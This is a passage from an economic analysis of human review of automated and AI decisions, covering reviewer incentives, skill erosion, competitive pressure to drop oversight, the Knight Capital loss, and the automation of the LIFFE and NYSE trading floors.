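The strength of people's reactions in practice is less clear. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, accurate AI predictions reduced participants' effort, but this made their own judgments only slightly less precise. The participants did a short online task with a reward for accuracy. A full-time reviewer who sees one error a week might react more strongly.

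### What restores attention

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm insert known errors at random and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. In theory, this solves the problem because the reviewer's reward no longer depends on how often the software fails. If 5% of items contain a planted error, the bonus must again be at least $67, or $2 divided by 5% × 60%, but the firm now pays it on only the 3% of items where the reviewer catches a planted error. The average cost is therefore $2 per item, regardless of the software's accuracy. Reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones without checking, so they catch the real ones too.

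The firm also has to prepare the planted errors, pay for the time spent reviewing them and remove any that the reviewer misses. Planted errors are harder to recognise if they reuse the software's past mistakes. If reviewers only approve or reject, one who rejects everything catches every planted error, so the firm must also penalise rejecting correct output. This problem does not arise in Yin and colleagues' model, which assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. Their method cut the budget needed for statistical estimates by about 70% to 80% in simulations, but these relied on assumptions about how workers respond to pay.

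Ordinary audits do not help much if the firm uses them only to measure accuracy. If it rechecks one decision in ten and pays a bonus only when an audited decision is right, the bonus must be ten times as large to give reviewers the same incentive. The firm pays it a tenth as often, so expected pay stays the same, and the audits cost extra.

A bonus for a whole batch can be much cheaper. Suppose the software is wrong 0.5% of the time and the firm pays the bonus only if all 200 decisions in a batch turn out right. A reviewer who checks every decision has a 67% chance of earning it, compared with 37% for one who checks none. A bonus of about $1,320 is enough to justify $400 worth of effort, and it costs the firm about $4.40 per decision on average instead of $665. However, a careful reviewer still earns no bonus for a third of the batches, and the firm has to find out whether all 200 decisions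 were right. Yin and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of tasks, any payment based only on accuracy must keep rising as the error rate approaches zero.

Paying reviewers for observed effort would avoid the paradox, since the firm would only have to cover the $2. Dell'Acqua recorded the recruiters' clicks and the seconds they spent on each application, and firms could do the same. But a reviewer can open every document without reading it. The method should work better when a proper check leaves evidence, such as a recalculated payout.

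Making checks easier also helps, because a lower e reduces the required bonus. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that people engaged more with AI output when verifying it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software that helps people check the legal requirements in cases that courts decide without a response from the defendant. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by more than 25%. A second AI system can provide another check, but several similar ones may add little. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine AI judges whose shared errors made it worth only about two independent votes.

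A firm can also stop sending people the easy cases. In the earlier insurance example, the error rate was 0.98% across all claims and 8% among the unusual ones. A reviewer who sees only the unusual claims needs a bonus of about $42, compared with $340 for one who sees every claim. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the most accurate policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave the remaining cases to people. Showing them the AI's predictions for those cases made almost no difference.

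A less obvious remedy is to use worse software. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes a model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues in which a better AI can harm a firm by making its employees less motivated. Dell'Acqua's results give little reason to try this, because recruiters using the weaker software were right 75.4% of the time, while the better software alone was right 85% of the time.

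### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Even an attentive reviewer will miss errors if their skill has eroded. In the model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people learn when they work on cases that the AI gets wrong, and their skill fades when they leave the work to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work through this share of cases themselves:

forgetting rate / (learning rate × p + forgetting rate)

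If people learn five times as fast as they forget, the share of cases they would have to handle without decisive help from the AI is 50% when the AI is wrong 20% of the time and 91% when it is wrong 2% of the time. *The Institutional Window* estimates that for radiologists the share would be more than nine in ten. People may also learn from checking correct output, which would lower the share. It would still rise as the AI improved, unless people learned as much from checking a correct output as from diagnosing a failure. A firm that followed this advice would lose most of the labour savings it hoped for.

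The experimental evidence is less direct. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) suggests that expertise may erode when people follow incorrect AI advice. It cites a study in which people who used AI from the start showed less brain activity than those who first worked alone, but lower activity during a task does not show a lasting loss of skill. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with the weaker software improved as they worked, but they were hired for only an hour. Neither result shows what happens to a reviewer over several years.

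Prasanna Tambe of Wharton suggests occasionally taking the AI away so that people keep their skills, though the firm would work more slowly during those periods.

### The break-even error rate with realistic reviewers

The table applies the measured catch rates to the earlier example, in which a review costs $2 and the firm bears the whole $500 loss from an error. The 1% rates of wrongful override are assumptions. The third row uses the results from *EduPanel* and treats every false alarm as an override.

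| Reviewer | Break-even error rate if a wrongful override costs $50 | Break-even error rate if it costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example: d = 60%, f = 1% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Similar to journal reviewers: d = 30%, f = 1% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Video experts: d = 44%, f = 10% | 3.1% | 19.3% |
| Lowest X-ray result: d = 12%, f = 1% | 4.1% | 10.8% |

If the software is wrong 2% of the time, a firm saves money by dropping its reviewers in six of these eight cases, even though it bears the full cost of every error. Paying reviewers to stay attentive also raises the threshold, the error rate above which review saves money. If a review costs $4.40, as with the batch bonus, the lowest threshold in the table doubles to 1.6%.

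Even mediocre reviewers can be worth their cost when errors do far more damage than wrongful overrides. Suppose an uncaught error costs the firm $50,000 and a wrongful override costs $50, perhaps because it only delays a payment. Reviewers who perform like the video experts would then pay for themselves if the software were wrong about once in every 3,100 decisions.

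## How does a cost gap turn into lost sales?

Human review can leave a firm with higher costs than a rival that skips it, especially if both firms bear only part of the loss from their errors. How many customers the firm loses as a result depends on how easily they can switch and on how the two firms compete.

### The same gap in different markets

Suppose an automated firm spends $40 on each unit, including the errors it pays for, and a firm with human oversight spends $43. Customers see no difference in reliability.

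If the goods are identical, customers know both prices, and either firm can supply everyone, the overseen firm sells nothing. It loses money at any price below $43, so the automated firm charges just under $43 and takes every order. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The overseen firm would lose every sale even if its costs were only one cent higher than the automated firm's.

Often firms must decide in advance how much they can supply, for instance how many vehicles to buy, and the price then settles at whatever level sells the total. This is Cournot competition. Suppose the price in dollars is 100 minus total output. Each firm picks the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces:

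automated firm's output = (60 − overseen firm's output) / 2

overseen firm's output = (57 − automated firm's output) / 2

Both conditions hold when the automated firm makes 21 units and the overseen firm makes 18. The price is then $61. The automated firm has 54% of sales and a profit of $441, while the overseen firm has 46% and a profit of $324. The automated firm doesn't make more because the extra output would lower the price of everything it sells. The overseen firm would stop selling only if its unit cost reached $70.

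The firm that kept review still has a reason to drop it, because its profit would rise from $324 to $400. If both firms had started with review, each would have earned $361. The first to drop it would then have gained $80, and the other would have lost $37.

Most products also differ in location, design or brand. Suppose every customer buys one unit, and their preferences spread evenly from those who would pay t dollars extra for the automated firm's version to those who would pay t dollars extra for the overseen firm's. In this standard model, named after the economist Harold Hotelling, the overseen firm's share is

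50% − cost gap / (6t)

When t is $10, the firms charge $51 and $52, so their prices differ by only $1 although their costs differ by $3. The overseen firm absorbs part of its extra cost and keeps 45% of the market, but it loses all its customers when t is $1.

| Market | Overseen firm's share of sales |
|---|---|
| Identical goods, competition on price | 0% |
| Weak preferences (t = $2) | 25% |
| Strong preferences (t = $10) | 45% |
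| Identical goods, competition on quantity | 46% |

Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, can turn a small gap into a large one. Traders of futures on German government bonds, for example, wanted to trade where the other traders were. Suppose the customers with strong preferences also gain 8 cents for every percentage point by which their firm's share exceeds its rival's. If the prices stay at $51 and $52, the automated firm's small lead attracts more customers until it has 75% of the market. At 10 cents a point or more, one firm ends up with all the customers. If the effect is strong enough, it can be the firm with the higher price, because customers stay where most of the others already are.

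A firm's fixed costs, which it pays however much it sells, determine whether it can survive on a smaller market share. If each firm in the Cournot example also has fixed costs of $350, two overseen firms earn $11 each. When one drops its check, that firm earns $91 and the other loses $26. If the loser closes, the survivor can raise its price from $61 to $70.

Oversight can also be a fixed cost, such as a training programme for reviewers. If it costs the overseen firm $60 in total instead of $3 a unit, both firms make 20 units and split the market equally. The overseen firm earns $60 less but loses no sales unless the cost eventually forces it to close.

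### How long high-cost firms survive

Market selection, the process by which firms with higher costs or worse products shrink or close, is often slow. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in the average US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the ratio is above five. By comparison, the overseen firm in the example gets only 7% less output for its money than its rival.

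The productivity gap between plants has not narrowed in more recent data. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024), a US plant at the 75th percentile of its industry produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work in 2021 as one at the 25th, up from about 2.3 times in 1987. Some plants produce more per hour because they have more machinery, but the ratio also rose when all inputs were counted, from about 1.6 to 1.7.

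Syverson explains how such gaps can last. Each firm has an ideal size, because its costs rise as it expands or because it must lower its price to win more customers. Efficient firms therefore grow larger but do not take the whole market. A firm closes when it is not productive enough to cover its fixed costs, and how productive it must be depends on wages and the strength of competition.

Firms need higher productivity to survive where customers can switch easily. *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson, 2012) summarises a study of 443 US manufacturing industries, which found that productivity varied less between plants in industries with more interchangeable products. The same pattern appears within the ready-mixed concrete industry, where producers compete mainly with others nearby because concrete is costly to transport. In areas with more construction, and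 therefore more producers, the least efficient plants were more productive than the least efficient ones elsewhere. Transport costs do not protect a firm that delivers its service online from distant competitors.

The closest parallel to an oversight cost in this research is the US Clean Air Act. Plants in heavily polluting industries had to cut emissions if their county exceeded the pollution limits, while rivals in cleaner counties did not. Using data from 1972 to 1993, Syverson and two colleagues found that the rules lowered the productivity of surviving plants by 4.8% on average. This is small compared with the usual productivity gaps between plants, but it cost manufacturers the equivalent of about 8.8% of the sector's profits. The estimate excludes plants that closed, so it may understate the burden.

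Productivity gaps between plants are large but shrink over time, so they do not prove that a firm can survive with a permanent cost disadvantage. On average, a plant keeps 60% to 80% of its gap from one year to the next, so half of a disadvantage disappears within about one to three years. A firm that keeps paying for oversight will not catch up in this way unless it saves money elsewhere. Some of the measured gap also reflects differences in price rather than efficiency, because most studies measure output by revenue, which makes a plant that charges high prices look productive.

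*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) separates plants' efficiency from their prices by studying industries where quantities and prices can be observed separately, including cardboard boxes, white bread and sugar. More efficient plants tended to charge less. But a change in demand for a plant's products had four times as much effect on its survival as a change of the same size in its physical productivity. Markets therefore select firms for profit, and efficiency is only one source of profit. A firm that pays for human oversight can survive higher costs if the oversight brings in enough extra demand, though much of a plant's demand comes from things unrelated to quality, such as an established customer base.

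Building that customer base takes time. Syverson reports that new plants were slightly more efficient than established competitors but sold only a fraction as much, and that the sales gap closed slowly. A low-cost automated entrant may face the same delay.

Selection by cost also seems to have weakened in the United States. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that firms' employment responds less to their productivity than it used to. But less productive businesses can survive and still stay small. Smith, Blackwood and colleagues (2025), in *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion*, found that the productivity gap between the least productive American retail stores and mid-ranked stores widened between 1987 and 2017, but narrowed when stores with more employees were given more weight. Many of the less productive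 stores stayed open, while more of the business went to chains whose stores differed little in productivity.

### Speed as a separate advantage

Human approval takes time, and a slow firm can lose sales to a faster one even if their costs are the same. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded what the five largest US online sellers of allergy drugs charged for them each hour. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one changed prices once a day, and two changed them only once a week, early on Sunday mornings. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

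When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fast retailers made 13% and 34% more changes to their own prices for that product over the next three days than they otherwise would have. A slow retailer that cuts its price can therefore expect a fast rival to undercut it before it can respond.

This gives the slow retailer less reason to cut prices. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 84 units, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, both charge $28 and earn $1,568. If the slow seller must set its price first and the fast one can react, the slow seller does best to charge $30, and the fast one responds with $28.50. The slow seller then earns $1,575 and the fast one $1,624.50. The slow seller loses market share but earns slightly more than before, because customers pay higher prices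 to both sellers.

Brown and MacKay applied a richer model of this kind to the five retailers. They estimated that, compared with a market in which all five set prices simultaneously, the pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, with the fastest firms gaining the most.

These results do not isolate the effect of human approval. Brown and MacKay attribute the slower schedules to software, hardware and management constraints, and the five retailers may differ in many other ways that affect prices. A firm can also keep people involved without slowing every price change. Retailers usually update their pricing programs less often than their prices, so a person could approve each new version of the program and then let it set prices.

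Petrol stations in Germany provide evidence on what happens when several rivals automate. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, and its developers said most customers let it run without human intervention. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not see which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such shifts occurred within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test.

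Stations with better managers might be more likely to buy the software and also earn more for other reasons. To separate the software's effect from the manager's, the economists compared stations by how widely their brand had adopted the software, since a brand's head office may help its stations pay for it. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, report in an article of the same title that adoption raised a station's margin, the difference between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15%.

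The gain depended on whether rivals also adopted the software. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, by almost 40% compared with areas where none did. An earlier draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), found no change in average margins where only one of two stations had the software. Where both did, margins began to rise after about a year. Stations had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which made undercutting pointless.

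The first petrol station to automate its pricing did not clearly gain at the expense of a rival whose prices people still set. The gain was larger when both automated, and drivers paid for it. The prospect of higher profits for both stations still creates pressure to remove people from pricing, even if neither station loses sales. The study measured margins per litre, so it does not show whether customers moved from one station to another.

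### When buyers reward reliability

Customers can reverse a cost disadvantage if they value the check enough. In the Hotelling example, if every customer would pay v dollars extra for the overseen firm's reliability, its share becomes

50% + (v − cost gap) / (6t)

The overseen firm therefore has the advantage whenever customers value the check at more than the cost gap. In the earlier example with an error rate of 1.5%, a firm that bears a quarter of the loss spends 87 cents more on review than it saves, but the customer saves $3.38. A customer who knew this would pay the extra 87 cents.

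Customers may find it hard to know which firm makes fewer errors. The reviewer in that example reduces the error rate from 1.5% to 0.6%. Someone who makes one claim a year would meet an error about once in 67 years without review and once in 167 years with it, which is too rarely to compare insurers from personal experience. A hospital that submits 10,000 claims a year would see about 150 errors from one insurer and 60 from the other, and could easily tell which was better. Firms that sell to large, regular buyers are therefore more likely to profit from oversight than firms that sell to the public.

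Individual customers can rely on a firm's reputation, which pools the experience of many people. But fear of a bad reputation deters a firm from dropping the check only if it expects to lose more in future profits than it saves before customers notice. A firm that handles 100,000 decisions a year would save about $87,500 a year by dropping the check, or about $175,000 if customers took two years to react. A firm that is close to bankruptcy or about to leave the market has little future profit to protect.

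A warranty works faster because the customer does not need to know the error rate. If both firms promised to repay customers for every error, it would cost the overseen firm an average of $2.25 per decision and the automated firm $5.63. The automated firm would have to raise its price, drop the warranty or start checking its decisions. But a warranty only works if the firm has the money to pay and the customer can recognise and prove the error, and a person whose loan application was wrongly refused may never find out about the mistake.

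Certificates can help with errors that customers cannot recognise, if an outsider tests the right thing. A certificate that a person reviews every decision is weak evidence of how many errors get through, since reviewers often miss more than half of them. Certifying the error rate after review would be more useful, and an inspector could estimate that rate by rechecking a sample of decisions.

None of this helps when the buyer is not the person who suffers, as when an employer buys software to screen job applicants.

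### Why rare disasters mislead the market

A firm that spends too little on checking for frequent small errors soon finds out, because the errors show up in its accounts every year. But the risk of a rare disaster can stay hidden for much longer than a careful rival can afford to wait.

Suppose a check costs $3 million a year, and skipping it creates a 5% chance each year of a $100 million loss that would ruin the firm. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so the check is worth its cost. Yet the chance that a firm without it gets through ten years unharmed is

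0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

During those years the firm earns $30 million more than a careful rival with the same sales. The extra money lets it cut prices, expand and attract investors, and makes it look like the better firm. If the careful rival can survive only five years of this competition, the reckless firm has a 77% chance of outlasting it. Limited liability makes the risk more attractive, because the owners can lose no more than they invested.

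The illusion becomes stronger with more firms. If ten firms skip the check and their disasters are independent, the chance that at least one of them gets through the decade unharmed is about 99.99%. The most profitable firm at the end is almost certain to be one that took the risk, and others may copy it.

A clean record takes a long time to become informative. If an investor at first thinks a firm is equally likely to be completely safe or to run the 5% yearly risk, then after ten clean years the investor should still put the chance that the firm is risky at 37%. It would take 58 clean years to bring that below 5%.

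### Knight Capital

Srivastava and Sah illustrated their formula with the loss at Knight Capital, which accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Knight lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) issued by the SEC, the American securities regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

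The cause was a defect in an old function of Knight's order-routing software, which sent customers' orders to exchanges. Knight had stopped using the function in 2003 but never removed it. In 2005, programmers moved the code that stopped the function once an order was complete, and nobody retested it. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the function. A rival that retested its unused code during that time would have paid for work with no visible return.

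In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the signal that had once activated the old function. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. On August 1, that server received 212 customer orders and kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled them. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second, which was too many for a person to approve individually.

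Knight had people on the loop. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the fault, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that unusually large positions were building up. The screen did not show the firm's limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which activated the old function there too. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

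The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Suppose the check had cost $500 and a second technician would have caught 60% of such mistakes. The check would have paid for itself if even one installation in about 550,000 led to a $460 million loss. Knight could not have known that a mistake would cost so much, but it had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate prices. For losses of that size, the check would have paid for itself if one installation in about 9,000 failed. Knight responded to the 2011 error by fixing the system involved, without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

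Knight bore most of the loss itself, so it had a strong reason to check. Its orders also helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, which hurt some other traders and benefited others. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, less than 3% of what it lost in the market. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses had nearly bankrupted the firm. In July 2013 Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

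## What happened to human-run trading floors and telephone exchanges?

The effect of a cost gap on sales varied widely in three cases where people competed with machines. A London trading floor lost its biggest market to a computerised rival in less than two years. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) automated, kept its trading floor and still lost most of its share of trading. The American telephone company AT&T kept employing operators to connect calls for almost 90 years after the invention of a machine that could do it, and dominated its industry throughout.

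The contests are only indirect evidence about human oversight, because computers took over handling orders at the financial exchanges while people still decided many of the trades. The closest parallel to a human in the loop is the NYSE, where until late 2006 a person on the floor normally had to execute each order that arrived by computer.

### How London lost the Bund

A Bund future is a contract to buy or sell Bunds, which are ten-year German government bonds, at a set price on a later date. The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) introduced the contract in 1988, and within a year it was the exchange's biggest product. LIFFE used open outcry, in which traders on a floor call out their buying and selling prices. A customer's broker had to pass each order to a second broker on the floor, who found someone to take the other side.

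In an electronic market, the customer's broker types the order into a terminal, and a computer matches it with the best opposite order. This saves the cost of the floor broker and much of the paperwork after the trade. Seventeen German banks set up such an exchange in Frankfurt in 1990, which was later renamed Eurex.

Eurex launched a Bund future almost identical to London's in November 1990, but its cheaper technology did not attract most of the trading. Cantillon and Yin (2008) recount in *Competition between Exchanges* that leading German banks agreed in 1991 to keep offering to buy and sell on Eurex, which raised its share of trading to almost 20%. The share stayed at about 30% from 1992 to 1996. Traders stayed in London because most of the trading was still there.

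*Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (Pirrong, 2005) reports that LIFFE had about 65% of trading in Bund futures at the start of 1997. It lost roughly one percentage point a month that year and eight points a month between January and July 1998. By October 1998, Eurex had more than 99.9% of trading.

Traders began to leave LIFFE's floor in London while its prices were still about as good as those on Eurex, its electronic rival. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell, was similar on the two exchanges, and on most measures it was slightly smaller on LIFFE until LIFFE's market share had fallen below 20%. The floor also seems to have offered some protection against better-informed traders, who can hide more easily in an anonymous electronic market. On days when an exchange traded between 100,000 and 200,000 contracts, an order of a given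 size moved the price about 3.5 times as much on Eurex as on LIFFE.

Frankfurt's advantage was that trades cost less to process there. Pirrong cites an estimate by the accountants Price Waterhouse that executing a contract on an electronic exchange cost about a third as much in labour and equipment as open outcry. Eurex also charged lower fees, about 33 cents per contract in 1997 compared with LIFFE's 66 cents.

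These savings mattered only once Eurex could handle large orders nearly as well as LIFFE. In October 1997, a 100-contract trade still cost about $4 less per contract on LIFFE, including the fee and the order's effect on the price. Eurex's growing volume then reduced that effect, and by November the trade cost roughly the same on both exchanges. In January 1998 Eurex capped each trader's total fees at 4,500 marks a year, so its larger customers paid no fees on further trades. For them, a 100-contract trade was now about 50 cents cheaper per contract on Eurex. Eurex gained 17 percentage points of market share that month, its biggest single jump. LIFFE did not cut its fee from 42 pence to 25 until late March.

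LIFFE's decline was gradual at first because an exchange can lose a lot of business before its customers suffer. In Pirrong's data, trading was almost as cheap on days with 120,000 contracts as on days with 200,000, but at 40,000 an order moved the price far more. Once LIFFE's volume fell towards that level, each departure gave the remaining traders another reason to leave. "At 45 percent you've already lost," says a former chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, whom Pirrong quotes on how incumbents lose such contests.

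Pirrong estimates that a difference of about 3% in total trading costs was enough to move the entire market. In the earlier example of competition on quantity, a firm whose unit costs were 7.5% higher than its rival's kept 46% of sales. The Bund contest shows that a much smaller gap can lose a firm all its sales when customers want to trade where others do.

But a 3% gap would have had little effect without the German banks. If Eurex's market had been no deeper than in June 1997, it would still have been more expensive for all but fairly small trades, even with its new fees. The banks that owned Eurex sent it enough orders in its early years to bring its costs close to London's. In 1997 German members still accounted for 81% of its volume.

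Eurex's next campaign, to win the market for US government bond futures from the Chicago Board of Trade, supports this view. The Chicago exchange cut its fees just before Eurex arrived, and Eurex had no group of owners there with large orders to send. Eurex won only a trivial share in its first months. Pirrong concludes that an entrant will rarely take over such a market, because it needs both a loyal source of orders and an incumbent that reacts too slowly.

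LIFFE might have kept the Bund for longer if it had cut its fees in January. But lower fees would not have removed the brokers' extra labour costs, and Eurex could have cut its own fees again. When LIFFE began trading the contract electronically in August 1998, it had almost no market share left.

### Who moved to Frankfurt

Pirrong's account rests on prices and trading volumes. Cantillon and Yin instead examined which financial firms joined LIFFE or Eurex between 1990 and 1999. They treated companies with the same owner as one group, because a bank may hold several memberships. Of the 361 groups that had belonged to neither exchange and then joined one, 285 chose Eurex. At most 11 groups left LIFFE for Eurex during the decade, although others joined Eurex while keeping their LIFFE membership.

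One explanation for Eurex's success is that it could put a terminal anywhere regulators allowed, while LIFFE's members needed staff in London to trade on its floor. American regulators permitted Eurex's terminals, and by October 1997 about 18% of its Bund volume came from the United States. A European Union directive that took effect in 1996 gave trading firms in other member countries the same access. Cantillon and Yin's *How and When Do Markets Tip?* (2007), a preliminary version of the study, attributes Eurex's success mainly to the combination of electronic trading and this deregulation.

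The later versions reversed this conclusion. The 2008 draft found that deregulation had made joining Eurex cheaper but had only a marginal effect on membership, and that differences between traders mattered more. Some cared less about being in the busiest market and were content with Eurex's lower fees. Others wanted Eurex's other products, which accounted for 83–90% of the extra profit from membership. *Competition between Exchanges* (Cantillon and Yin, 2010), another unfinished draft, estimated that firms belonging to both exchanges had delayed LIFFE's defeat by a few years, since they could use Eurex without leaving LIFFE.

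Membership records cannot show where a firm with access to both exchanges sent its orders, so they are poor evidence on why trading moved so suddenly in 1998. The fee cuts Pirrong describes explain the timing better, while the newcomers help explain how Eurex had become large enough by then for the cuts to work. In both accounts, low costs alone were not enough, and neither account can separate the cost of floor brokers from the other advantages of a screen. For example, even if a human-run exchange had charged the same as Eurex, its members would still have been tied to a building in London.

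### New York's specialists

The NYSE ran its market through specialists, dealers who each handled particular stocks on the trading floor. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) explains that the specialist executed each trade by hand, which gave floor brokers a chance to join in or offer a better price. Specialists also traded for their own accounts and had some responsibility for keeping the market orderly. This system benefited investors but could also hurt them, because the people on the floor acted last and could take the most attractive trades for themselves.

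In January 2005, the NYSE took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute a small order that could trade immediately (SEC 2010). Its electronic rivals took a second or less, according to the SEC Historical Society. These delays added up because computer programs increasingly divided large orders into many small ones to avoid moving the price. By 2009, the average trade in NYSE-listed stocks was 268 shares. A program that sells 100,000 shares in pieces of that size, one at a time, has to make 374 trades. This takes more than an hour at 10.1 seconds per trade, but a little over four minutes at 0.7 seconds, the NYSE's average in October 2009.

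Despite the delay, the NYSE handled 79.1% of trading in its listed stocks in January 2005. A rule against "trade-throughs" helped it by preventing other markets from trading at a worse price than its floor displayed. If the floor offered a share at $20.00 and an electronic market offered it at $20.01, a buyer could not simply take the $20.01 offer, even if getting the better price meant waiting for a specialist who might no longer offer it.

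Regulation NMS, a set of rules that the SEC adopted in 2005, ended this protection for prices that traders could not access automatically. From March 2007, when the new rule began to apply, a buyer in a hurry could pay the extra cent and trade at once. The SEC wrote that nearly everyone who commented on the old protection considered it seriously outdated. It had limited how much business trading floors lost because of human delays.

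The NYSE responded with the Hybrid Market, introduced stock by stock between October 2006 and January 2007. It also hoped to give customers a choice between speed and a possibly better price, and to cope with growing volume. Previously, automatic execution was limited to orders of up to 1,099 shares, and traders had to request it and wait 30 seconds before using it again. The Hybrid Market raised the limit to a million shares and made automatic execution the default. If a stock's price moved too far too quickly, the system stopped automatic trading and returned the stock to the specialist's auction. In the first weeks, automatic trading was available 98.9% of the time. Specialists had roughly gone from handling trades themselves to supervising automatic trading, though they also still ran the daily opening and closing auctions.

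The NYSE automated trading in its stocks on different dates, which let Hendershott and Moulton compare the stocks before and after the change. They matched 500 NYSE stocks with 500 similar stocks on Nasdaq, an electronic exchange, to remove the effect of market-wide events. The floor's share of NYSE volume fell from 15% in the month before a stock's change to 11% in the month after, and the cost of trading rose.

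The published version, *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011), attributes the wider bid-ask spreads to adverse selection. A dealer loses money by selling shares to someone who knows the price is about to rise. Floor trading was slower, but it gave dealers a protection that execution times don't measure, because the same people dealt with each other every day and could give worse terms to anyone who took advantage of them. Someone trading anonymously by computer faces no such penalty, so dealers protect themselves by charging everyone a wider spread.

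The same study found that automation made prices more efficient by reducing random noise. The 2007 draft had instead found that short-lived price swings increased, so the efficiency finding seems more sensitive to the method than the finding on spreads.

Automating a different step, the updating of displayed prices, had reduced spreads. Specialists did this by hand until 2003, when the exchange began letting a computer do it whenever the list of waiting orders changed. Hendershott's *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* reports that spreads narrowed afterwards, particularly for large companies' shares. Specialists still executed most trades at that time, so the exchange had sped up its price updates without taking away their control over trading.

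### Why the NYSE kept losing share

The NYSE kept losing share of trading in its listed stocks after it automated, which suggests that customers had not left only because people were slow. Its share fell below 50% in June 2007 and to 45.8% in August, according to Institutional Investor's *Trading addition by subtraction*. By October 2009 it was 25.1%. About 21 of the 54 percentage points that the exchange lost after January 2005 were lost after August 2007, by which time it had already automated.

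The exchange was still slower than its competitors. It now took 0.7 seconds instead of 10.1, but by then some exchanges responded in less than a thousandth of a second. Institutional Investor reported in 2007 that many traders considered the Hybrid Market too slow for certain trades. Nasdaq and two newer markets, BATS and Knight Capital's Direct Edge, offered faster technology and low fees. BATS had won almost 6% of trading in NYSE-listed stocks within about four months.

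Human handling also remained expensive. Brokers generally charged no more than two cents a share for orders on the electronic systems, about half the rate for orders that needed people, a difference of about $2,000 on a sale of 100,000 shares. Large investors' average cost of trading NYSE-listed stocks, including commissions, fell from 17.51 to 14.80 hundredths of a percent between the year to June 2006 and the year to June 2007, saving them $271 on a million-dollar trade. The wider spreads that Hendershott and Moulton found on the NYSE itself are compatible with this fall, because investors could now trade elsewhere and paid lower commissions.

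Automation may have weakened the NYSE's appeal by making it more like its rivals. Rosenblatt and Gawronski (2007), in *News Flash*, compared the exchange to a tortoise that had tried to become a hare and lost its flexibility. Both worked for Rosenblatt Securities, a brokerage that wanted changes to the Hybrid Market. Their criticism fits the evidence that spreads widened, but it cannot show that an unchanged floor would have kept more customers. Without automatic execution, the NYSE's prices would have lost their legal protection.

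The NYSE also lost trading for a reason that had little to do with its use of people. Regulation NMS protected the best automatic price on any market, so an order could go wherever that price was, and the NYSE became one of many places to trade. Nasdaq-listed stocks had gone through a similar change years earlier, when trading spread from Nasdaq to rival electronic networks. The industry magazine The Trade reports that the fully electronic Nasdaq may also have lost market share in 2009, partly because traders moved to dark pools, private systems that do not display their prices. In September 2009, dark pools and brokers that matched orders internally handled about a quarter of all US share trading.

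Some of the lost trading may have stayed within the company. In 2006 the NYSE merged with Archipelago, an electronic exchange that became NYSE Arca. In September 2009 Arca handled 13.2% of trading in all US-listed stocks, almost as much as the NYSE's own 14.7%. Together they handled more than Nasdaq, which had 19.4%. The owner of a human-run market could compete through a separate automated one, so the floor's falling share overstates the owner's loss.

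The market had also grown. Average daily volume in NYSE-listed stocks rose from 2.1 billion shares in 2005 to 5.9 billion in the first ten months of 2009. Multiplying these averages by the exchange's market share at the start and end of the period gives about 1.7 billion shares a day in 2005 and 1.5 billion in 2009. The NYSE's volume shrank by only about a tenth, while the growth went to its competitors. Much of that growth came from trading by computer programs that had never depended on a specialist.

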